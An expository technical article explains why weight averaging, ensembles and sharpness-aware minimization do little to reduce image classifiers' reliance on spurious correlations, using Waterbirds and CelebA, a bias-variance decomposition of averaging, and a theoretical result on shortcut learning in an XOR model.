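# Why weight averaging, ensembles and flat minima do little against spurious correlations

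## Shortcuts, worst-group accuracy and the methods in question

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but not in general. If nearly every waterbird in a set of training photographs has water behind it, a neural network can score well by detecting water, and will then tend to misclassify a waterbird in a forest. The bird itself, which defines the label, is the core feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-rays instead of signs of disease.

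Weight averaging, ensembles and training for flat minima are general methods for making neural networks more accurate. In 2021 and 2022 researchers used them to raise the average score on a standard collection of image datasets whose test pictures look unlike the training pictures. The methods mostly do not make networks less dependent on shortcuts, though it was reasonable to hope they would. The explanation lies in the difference between test images that look new and test images in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong label.

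### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

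CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender as recorded in the collection's annotations. The correlation occurs naturally, as few of the men in the collection are blond.

A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so each dataset has four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for finding such groups without group labels, lists the group sizes.

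| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
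| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

Some well-known papers attach the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The correct assignment is the one given by the dataset's creators, who identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

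The minority groups, which have few training examples and a misleading shortcut, are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. In the Waterbirds training set, a waterbird is 19 times as likely as a landbird to have water behind it (95% against 5%), and a land background is equally strong evidence for a landbird. In CelebA, the evidence is much stronger in one direction. Men make up 48% of the people who are not blond and only 6% of those who are, so a male face counts about eight to one against "blond", while a female face counts less than two to one in favour. The shortcut therefore misleads a model almost entirely on blond men.

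Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that shows where such evidence enters a prediction. Write $x_{\text{core}}$ for the core feature, $a$ for the spurious one and $y$ for the label. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor represents the shortcut. It equals one when the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, but it is far from one in the Waterbirds training set. A classifier that is even slightly unsure about the bird therefore does better on the training distribution by using the background. The last factor also matters, because only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds and only 15% of the CelebA faces are blond. The group with the lowest accuracy in each dataset usually belongs to the rarer class, so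 part of its low accuracy may come from class imbalance rather than the shortcut.

Waterbirds has other flaws. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some pictures labeled "landbird" contain birds of both kinds, and comes with a corrected version of the dataset. Researchers still use Waterbirds, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

### What an average can hide

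A classifier that uses only the background, and predicts "waterbird" when it detects water and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). It would be wrong on all 240 minority images.

The test set contains as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, because a handful of waterbirds on land would give too noisy an estimate of accuracy for that group. The same classifier therefore gets exactly half of the test images right, yet a paper would normally report its average test accuracy as 95%. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does the same. A classifier can therefore have an average accuracy in the mid-nineties on Waterbirds while relying entirely on the background.

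Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is zero for the model that relies only on the background. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the proportions. But the measure is noisy. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation of one model's worst-group accuracy on that dataset at 3.7 percentage points, against 0.2 for its average accuracy. Small differences between methods on CelebA therefore mean little unless they hold across several training runs.

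### Ordinary training and two remedies

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a network, $f(x,\theta)$ for its prediction on image $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

Every image counts equally in the training loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of its terms. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network that reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds network did not rely on the background alone, since it classified more than half of the hardest group correctly. Both networks had classified nearly all of their training images correctly, including those from minority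 groups, but that accuracy on minority groups did not carry over to the test images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A network with enough parameters can fit every training image by using the shortcut for the majority and memorizing the exceptions. On Waterbirds, that leaves only 240 images to memorize. If the core feature is harder to extract and would leave more exceptions, training tends to favor the shortcut. Their simulations support this for models trained with extra weight on the minority groups. Making these models larger reduced worst-group accuracy only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature.

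ERM's worst-group accuracy also depends on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and reached worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. A method that improves on a 60% baseline may not improve on one already at 85%.

Group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average with a maximum. With $n_g$ training images in group $g$, it looks for

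$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac1{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises each group's weight in proportion to that group's loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and uses them to scale the network's update. This requires a group label for every training image, but none at test time. The network must also be kept from fitting every training image, because zero loss on all of them satisfies both the ERM and group DRO objectives. On CelebA, with standard settings, group DRO scored the same 41.1% on the worst group as ERM. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept the networks from fitting everything, group DRO rose to 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%.

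Last-layer retraining takes less computation. In an image classifier of this type, many layers turn a picture into a list of features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a decision. Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network with ERM, freeze the features, and refit only the final layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal-sized groups. They rely on their finding that the features already describe the bird quite well. One of their ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

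Averaging plays a small part even in last-layer retraining. The version that *ExMap* describes refits the last layer 20 times on different balanced subsamples and averages the resulting weights. For a linear layer, this is the same as averaging the outputs, and it reduces the noise from small subsamples. The balancing, not the averaging, removes the correlation between background and label.

### Weight averaging, ensembles and sharpness-aware minimization

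Group DRO and last-layer retraining both depend on group labels. The methods at issue in what follows use none.

An ensemble is a set of $M$ networks with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ whose predictions one averages. Weight averaging takes the mean of the parameters and produces a single network:

$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(x,\theta_m),\qquad f_{\text{WA}}(x)=f\Big(x,\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\theta_m\Big).$$

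Running an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times as much compute as running one network, while running a weight average takes no more than one. The two give nearly the same predictions when the networks are close together in parameter space. If the networks are far apart, the averaged network may perform worse than any of them, because a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters.

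One way to keep the networks close is to take them all from a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging, described in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), uses a high or cyclical learning rate late in training, saves a copy of the parameters every few passes through the data, and averages the copies. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), short for Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely, instead saves a copy after every update. It starts saving copies when the validation loss first stops falling and finishes when that loss has clearly begun to rise, which keeps overfitted copies out of the average.

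The other way is to train several networks separately from a shared pretrained start. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call their version DiWA. They start each run from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and vary the learning rate, data order, image augmentations and other settings. Networks from separate runs make less similar errors than copies from one run, so averaging them helps more. But the average sometimes did worse than the individual networks when the settings were extreme or the final layers began from different random values.

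Cha and colleagues attribute the success of weight averaging to flatness, meaning that the loss rises little when the parameters change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) pursues flatness directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set out to minimize the highest loss $L$ within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $w$:

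$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

together with the usual penalty on large parameters. Finding the exact maximum at every step would be far too slow. Over a short distance, however, the loss is close to linear, and a linear function rises fastest along its gradient. SAM therefore takes a step of length $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point:

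$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2},\qquad w\ \leftarrow\ w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (The full derivative contains further terms that involve second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues drop them for speed, and in an early test including them made the results worse.) Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM cut the test error of one network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Note that $L$ is the average loss over a batch of training images. Nothing in the update distinguishes a waterbird on land from any other picture.

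### How test data can differ from training data

Diversity shift means the test inputs look different from the training inputs, as when a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to classify sketches. Correlation shift means the inputs look familiar but the relation between some feature and the label has changed. The terms come from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) and are still used, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

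Ye and colleagues define both shifts over features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the test data, let $\mathcal S$ contain the feature values that occur in only one of them, and let $\mathcal T$ contain the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

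Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Waterbirds is an easy example if we treat the background as the only such feature and replace the integrals with sums. Land and water both occur in training and in testing, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is zero. But waterbirds appear in 85% of the training pictures with water backgrounds and only 22% of the test pictures with water backgrounds. For land backgrounds, the share of landbirds drops from 98% in training to 78% in testing. With these figures, the second formula gives a $D_{\text{cor}}$ of about 0.35. The link between background and label changes even though the correct label for any particular picture does not, so a duck in a forest is a waterbird in both sets.

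Subpopulation shift means that training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Yang and colleagues write the training distribution as $\sum_g\alpha_gP_g$ and the test distribution as $\sum_g\beta_gP_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are that group's shares of the training and test data.

Waterbirds shows both correlation shift and subpopulation shift, but either can occur without the other. Suppose 90% of training birds stood on land, landbirds and waterbirds alike, and half of the test birds did. The group proportions would change, but the background would not predict the label in either set. This is subpopulation shift without correlation shift, which Yang and colleagues call attribute imbalance. Kirichenko and colleagues built an example of the reverse, a variant of Waterbirds in which every training bird stands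 on its matching background. Two of the four groups are then missing from training, so no change of proportions could turn the training data into the test data, yet the link between background and label still breaks at test time. Worst-group accuracy in that variant was 38.4%. The distinction matters in practice because a method that rebalances groups needs at least some examples of each.

### The results that raised expectations

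DomainBed is a testing framework that fixes the code, network architecture and training procedure to compare methods fairly. Its five main datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet) each contain images from several sources or styles, called domains. PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The researcher trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each domain, and averages the results. By 2021 DomainBed was known for discouraging results, because plain ERM matched or beat most of the methods designed for generalizing to unseen domains.

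Against that background the following averages from 2021 and 2022 looked impressive.

| Method | Average accuracy over five datasets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | Cha and colleagues |
| SAM | 64.5% | Cha and colleagues |
| SWAD, one run | 66.9% | Cha and colleagues |
| ERM, improved initialization | 65.6% | Ramé and colleagues |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 67.2% | Ramé and colleagues |
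| DiWA, 20 networks | 67.6% | Ramé and colleagues |
| DiWA, 60 networks | 68.0% | Ramé and colleagues |

Averaging accounts for only part of the rise from 63.3% to 68.0%. Ramé and colleagues first fitted the final layer on frozen features and then trained the whole network, which by itself helped ERM. In their setup, the ensemble gained 1.6 points over ERM and the 60-network average gained 2.4. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD, measured against an ERM figure from earlier work. These are still solid improvements for methods that use no information about the test domain, and weight averaging requires no extra computation when the network is in use.

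These improvements also occur under one kind of shift, diversity shift. Ye and colleagues estimated diversity and correlation shift in a range of datasets by training a network to tell training examples from test examples and examining the features it relied on. They found mostly diversity shift in PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, and mostly correlation shift in a modified version of CelebA and in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label in training but mislead in testing. DomainBed averages therefore provide little evidence about how methods handle shortcuts like those in Waterbirds. Ramé and colleagues list the inability to handle correlation shift among the limitations of DiWA and of weight averaging in general, and they attribute it to the part of the error that averaging does not change.

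## Theory of averaging: which part of the error it removes

Networks trained with the same recipe make the same predictions on some test images and different predictions on others. Averaging can cancel these differences, but it leaves the errors that the networks share. Ramé and colleagues made this precise by extending an older formula for ensembles to weight averages. The extended formula splits the expected error into four terms, only one of which shrinks as the number of networks grows.

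### Deriving the decomposition

A test image $x$ has a label $y$, which is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The network outputs a number, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and $y$. Squared loss keeps the algebra simple, and similar decompositions exist for other losses.

Chance enters training through the sample of training images, their order, the random augmentations and the choice of settings. Let $l$ stand for one complete draw of all these things and $\theta(l)$ for the parameters that result. The mean prediction over all possible draws is $\bar f(x)=\mathbb E_l[f(x,\theta(l))]$. Bias is the distance from this mean to the label, and variance measures how much single networks scatter around the mean:

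$$\text{bias}(x,y)=y-\bar f(x),\qquad \text{var}(x)=\mathbb E_l\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))^2\big].$$

To get the expected error of one network, write $y-f$ as $(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$ and square it. The cross term has an expected value of zero, because $f$ equals $\bar f$ on average. What remains is

$$\mathbb E_l\big[(y-f(x,\theta(l)))^2\big]=\text{bias}^2(x,y)+\text{var}(x).$$

Now take an ensemble of $M$ networks. Their training draws need not be independent, but each must follow the same distribution. The expected output of the ensemble is then

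$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(x,\theta_m)\Big]=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\bar f(x)=\bar f(x),$$

which is the expected output of a single network. This one line is the whole reason why averaging leaves the bias unchanged. A larger ensemble gives a prediction closer to $\bar f(x)$, and if $\bar f(x)$ is far from the label, the prediction settles on the wrong value.

The scatter does change. The variance of a mean of $M$ quantities contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, all divided by $M^2$. With

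$$\text{cov}(x)=\mathbb E_{l,l'}\big[(f(x,\theta(l))-\bar f(x))\,(f(x,\theta(l'))-\bar f(x))\big]$$

for two different members of the ensemble, the variance of the ensemble is $\frac1M\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}M\text{cov}(x)$.

The last step goes from averaged predictions to averaged weights. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the parameters and $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ the displacement of network $m$ from it. For small displacements,

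$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla f(x,\bar\theta)^{\top}\Delta_m+O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

The displacements sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over the networks. The ensemble and the weight average therefore differ only by a term of the order of the squared displacement. Putting the pieces together, and taking the expectation over the test distribution $p_T$, gives the result of Ramé and colleagues:

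$$\mathbb E\big[\text{error of the weight average}\big]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac1M\text{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\text{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2),$$

where $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected square of the largest displacement. They call the final term locality.

Covariance cannot exceed variance, so an ensemble's expected squared error is never higher than that of its average member. The gain is $\frac{M-1}M(\text{var}-\text{cov})$. It is zero when all the networks make identical predictions and largest when their deviations from the mean are unrelated. As the number of networks $M$ grows, the error approaches $\text{bias}^2+\text{cov}$.

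Covariance also includes error that the members share by chance. Most ensembles train every member on the same images. If the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set happen to be unrepresentative, they skew every member, and the resulting error counts as covariance. Adding more networks will not remove this error, although a fresh sample of images would.

The locality term limits how different the networks can be. Its constant is unknown, so practitioners cannot use it to calculate how far apart the weights can safely be. In practice, Ramé and colleagues dropped the requirement that the weights be close and required only that the loss stay low along the straight line between them. Networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point usually meet this condition.

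Copies from a single training run need separate treatment because early and late copies have different distributions. Ramé and colleagues number the copies in random order, which gives each numbered copy the same distribution and doesn't change the average. If the members came from different recipes, the ensemble's bias would be the mean of their biases, so including a less biased recipe could make the ensemble less biased than a more biased recipe alone.

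Ramé and colleagues checked the role of disagreement between networks on OfficeHome, training on clip art, product pictures and photographs and testing on art. In sets of two to nine networks, they computed the ratio of differing errors to simultaneous errors for each pair. The gain from weight averaging rose with this ratio, and more steeply for larger sets, as the factor $(M-1)/M$ predicts. The weight average was also slightly but consistently more accurate than the ensemble of the same networks. The formula does not explain this difference, which falls within the locality term that it leaves unspecified.

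### A minority image and an unfamiliar style

Two invented images, both with the label 1, show how much the balance of the terms matters. One is a minority image, such as a waterbird in a forest. Networks mostly agree on it, with a mean prediction of 0.2. The other has an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch. The mean prediction for it is 0.6, but single networks vary widely. This example leaves out the locality term.

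| | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error, one network | Error, 20 networks | Limit for many networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority image | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar style | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

For the minority image, the error with 20 networks is $0.64+0.04/20+0.95\times0.01$, or about 0.65. Averaging removes 4% of the error. For the unfamiliar style, the error is $0.16+0.20/20+0.95\times0.05$, or about 0.22, and averaging removes 40%.

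Averaging can reduce squared error while also reducing classification accuracy. Suppose that an output above 0.5 means "waterbird" and that predictions follow a normal distribution. The mean prediction for the minority image is 0.2, so a single network classifies it correctly only about 7% of the time, when random variation raises its output above 0.5. An average of 20 networks varies less, so it is correct only 0.3% of the time, even though its squared error is slightly lower. On the unfamiliar image, where the mean prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, averaging raises accuracy from 59% to 66%.

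### Why a vote can make things worse

Majority votes show the same effect more starkly. Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, considers 21 classifiers that each err with probability 0.3, independently of one another. A majority vote is right when at least 11 of them are right. If each is right with probability $r$, this happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}r^k(1-r)^{21-k}.$$

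The vote is right 97.4% of the time for $r=0.7$, but only 2.6% of the time for $r=0.3$. Independence is usually the hard condition to meet, but when $r=0.3$ it makes the vote more reliably wrong.

The probability $r$ is defined for a single image, so a group's accuracy cannot be used in its place. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, an ERM network classified 60% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly. If separate networks each had an independent 60% chance of being right on every image in that group, a majority vote of 21 would be right 83% of the time. If they were all right on the same 60% of the images and wrong on the rest, the vote would stay at 60%. A single network's worst-group accuracy is 60% in both cases, so telling them apart requires training several networks and comparing their mistakes image by image.

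A condition on class-wide averages can also hold while voting fails on a subgroup. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, studies voting with two equally common classes. For voting to work, the classifiers must on average detect at least 50% of positives and raise false alarms on at most 50% of negatives. A classifier that uses only the background meets this condition on the Waterbirds training distribution, with rates of 95% and 5%, but a vote among any number of copies would still misclassify every waterbird on land.

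### How the theory links bias and variance to shifts

The decomposition holds for any test distribution. Ramé and colleagues make further assumptions to determine which term grows when the data change, and therefore when averaging helps.

For the bias, let $f_S(x)$ be the correct label of image $x$ under the training distribution and $f_T(x)$ its correct label under the test distribution. They assume that labels contain no noise. Some test images are of kinds that also occur in training (write $\mathcal X_{\text{both}}$ for these), and some are of kinds that do not ($\mathcal X_{\text{new}}$). On the shared images, the bias $f_T-\bar f$ is the sum of $f_T-f_S$ and $f_S-\bar f$. Squaring this sum gives their Proposition 4:

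$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E_{p_T}[\text{bias}^2]={}&\int_{\mathcal X_{\text{both}}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\mathcal X_{\text{both}}}(f_S-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx\\&+\int_{\mathcal X_{\text{both}}}2(f_T-f_S)(f_S-\bar f)\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\mathcal X_{\text{new}}}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx.\end{aligned}$$

The integral of $(f_T-f_S)^2$, which Ramé and colleagues call correlation shift, measures how much the correct labels have changed. The integral of $(f_S-\bar f)^2$ is the bias the networks already have on the training distribution, weighted by how often each image occurs in the test data. The product term is an interaction between the two. The integral over new images is support mismatch, the bias on images unlike any in training.

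Ramé and colleagues' main result, Proposition 2, is a simplified version that assumes the difference between the two labelling functions is bounded and the bias on the training distribution is small, meaning $|f_S(x)-\bar f(x)|\le\epsilon$ for every $x$ that can occur in training. The bias at test time then consists of correlation shift, support mismatch and a remainder of order $\epsilon$. Averaging does not change bias, so it does not help against correlation shift, and they report such a failure on Colored MNIST.

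Their result for the variance rests on stronger assumptions. They fix the training set and the starting point, and consider networks so wide that a Gaussian process describes their predictions. The process depends on a kernel $K(x,x')$, a measure of how strongly a training step on one image changes the output for another. They also assume that every training image has the same value $K(x,x)=\lambda_S$ and that different training images barely influence each other. Under these assumptions, the variance at a test image $x$ is approximately

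$$\text{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac1{\lambda_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the $n_S$ training images. Each similar training image pins down the prediction a little more, and an image that resembles none of them keeps its full variance. Averaged over the test set, this becomes

$$\mathbb E[\text{var}]=\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\text{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

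MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the training images and the test images. $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ describe how similar the test images are to themselves and to each other, and $\epsilon$ here bounds the similarity between different training images. So variance grows as the test images move away from the training images, which is diversity shift. Averaging divides this variance by $M$.

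Image classifiers of ordinary width, fine-tuned from a pretrained start, need not satisfy these assumptions. The result makes the direction of the effect plausible but gives little information about its size. Diversity shift can also increase bias as well as variance, because sketches can fall outside the training distribution (support mismatch). Pretraining may reduce this bias by giving photographs and sketches similar features, but averaging does not.

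### Waterbirds does not fit the simplified result

Proposition 2 does not support the argument that averaging fails on Waterbirds because the background is a spurious correlation, correlation shift produces bias, and averaging does not remove bias. The conclusion of that argument may well be right.

The bird is visible in every Waterbirds picture and determines the label in both training and testing, so $f_T=f_S$. Apart from a few labelling errors, the correlation-shift and interaction terms are therefore zero. All four groups occur in training, so there should be little support mismatch. According to Proposition 2, the bias on the Waterbirds test set should be about as small as $\epsilon$, yet ordinary networks misclassify a large share of the waterbirds on land.

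The confusion comes from using one name for two quantities. The formula of Ye and colleagues, which gives a correlation shift of about 0.35 on Waterbirds, covers only features that do not determine the label, such as the background. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that both distributions share one labelling rule. Ramé and colleagues present their term as a measure of the same kind of shift, but they condition on the whole image, including the bird. If the image determines the label and the labelling rule is the same in both distributions, their term is always zero, however misleading the background is. Colored MNIST differs because its makers also flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape no longer determines the label. Colour then carries real information about the label, and that relation reverses at test time.

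Bias on Waterbirds must therefore enter through the term that Proposition 2 drops by assumption, the training bias reweighted by the test distribution. This is an inference from Proposition 4; Ramé and colleagues do not discuss Waterbirds in these terms. Let $b_g$ be the mean squared bias in group $g$, and let $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ be the group's shares of the training and test data. The term is then $\sum_g\alpha_gb_g$ in training and $\sum_g\beta_gb_g$ in testing.

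Suppose that the squared bias is 0.64 for waterbirds on land and 0.01 for every other group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so the average over the training distribution is only 0.017. They make up 11% of the test images, which raises the average to 0.080. The squared bias within the group is 0.64 in both cases. The labels and the kinds of image are also the same, so the average rises only because waterbirds on land are a larger share of the test images.

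The small-bias assumption requires a small bias on every image that can occur in training, including those from rare groups. Ramé and colleagues defend it by pointing to large networks, large and representative training sets, and well-chosen settings, and they add that their method keeps the copy with the highest validation accuracy from each run. These are good reasons to expect a small *average* bias on the training distribution. High validation accuracy does not guarantee a small bias on every image, because it is also an average over that distribution.

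Kirichenko and colleagues built a variant of Waterbirds with no minority images, and there the bias on waterbirds on land counts as support mismatch instead. A network may behave almost the same whether the minority share is a fraction of a percent or zero, but the error falls under a different term of the proposition in each case, and averaging reduces neither term.

None of this proves that errors on minority groups are mostly bias. Because a network sees few examples of such a group, separate runs might differ more on it than on other groups. If they did, averaging would help the minority more than the majority.

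The variance formula gives some reason to doubt this, because it contains no labels. Thousands of training pictures have land backgrounds, and more than a thousand show waterbirds. If similarity to training pictures limits variance, the networks should mostly agree about a picture of a waterbird on land, even though nearly all the training pictures with land backgrounds are labeled as landbirds. But this argument relies on a result about very wide networks that assumes pictures have no influence on each other, which is unlikely for pictures with similar backgrounds.

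### Why separate runs would share the same bias

Every member of an ensemble minimizes the same average loss on the same data, so all of them are pushed toward the shortcut. Random starting values and data order could still lead some networks to rely on the bird. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this almost never happens in one simple setting.

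Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own, so a network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of minority examples. The remaining $d-3$ numbers are noise.

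LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer network whose neurons pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They train both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples, and they never reuse an example.

When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, and the other settings fall within stated ranges, they prove that after a number of steps proportional to about $\log(d)/\eta$, with $\eta$ the learning rate,

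$$\text{accuracy on the majority}\ \ge\ 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{accuracy on the minority}\ \le\ d^{-C},$$

with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for some large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, the network becomes right on nearly every majority example and wrong on nearly every minority example. It does so even with as much training data as would suffice to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof follows the weights through training. At the start the network's outputs are close to zero, and every example pushes about equally hard on the weights. Most examples push the weight on $x_3$ in the same direction, whereas the pushes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly cancel until a neuron has begun to combine them. Within a short time each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the sign that makes the shortcut useful, and from then on it grows geometrically:

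$$|w_{\text{sp}}|\ \text{grows per step by about}\ \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}|+\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the size of the initial weights. The part of each neuron that detects the core feature can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the constant that gets it going is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. The shortcut has an enormous head start.

Later in training, the spurious feature's head start suppresses learning of the core feature. The network now classifies majority examples with high confidence, so their loss and gradients are small, and the core feature grows exponentially more slowly as confidence rises. Minority examples still produce large gradients, but they are too rare to reverse this before training ends.

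The probability in the theorem is over the random initial weights and batches, so nearly every run ends with the same rule. In the decomposition, minority examples therefore have a large bias and almost no variance. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not study ensembles, but a bound for them follows from a simple argument. A majority vote can be right only where at least half of its members are right, so if each member is right on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the minority examples, the vote can be right on at most a fraction $2\delta$ of them, however many members it has.

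How far this carries over to real networks depends heavily on the size of the minority. The theorem requires the minority share to shrink toward zero as $d$ grows, but on Waterbirds it is fixed at 5%. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof, and these are more hopeful. The weight on the shortcut rises until the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its actual reliability, $1-\lambda$. If the weight overshoots, errors on minority examples reduce it, and the core feature can grow.

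In simulations with 100 dimensions and ten neurons, several neurons learned the core feature around step 500 when the minority was large enough. These neurons made little use of the shortcut, while others continued to rely on it. With larger minority shares, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the shortcut remained in their weights. The split between neurons may explain why last-layer retraining works, since retraining would give more weight to the neurons that detect the core feature.

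For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

once the shortcut has settled. At a minority share of 5%, the rate is 0.28. At 1% it is 0.09, so the core feature needs about three times as long to overtake the shortcut. Networks that stop training before that point would all share the same bias, and networks that train well past it might not. In this model, then, a shared bias on the minority is a matter of rare examples and limited training, and more training could remove an error that averaging cannot.

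Other differences from Waterbirds have opposing effects. Because every batch is new, the simulated networks cannot memorize minority examples. A network trained on Waterbirds sees the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly, and once it has memorized them, they stop pushing it toward the core feature. But Waterbirds networks usually start from ImageNet pretraining and already have features that describe birds, whereas the networks in the theorem start from small random weights. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and binary inputs.

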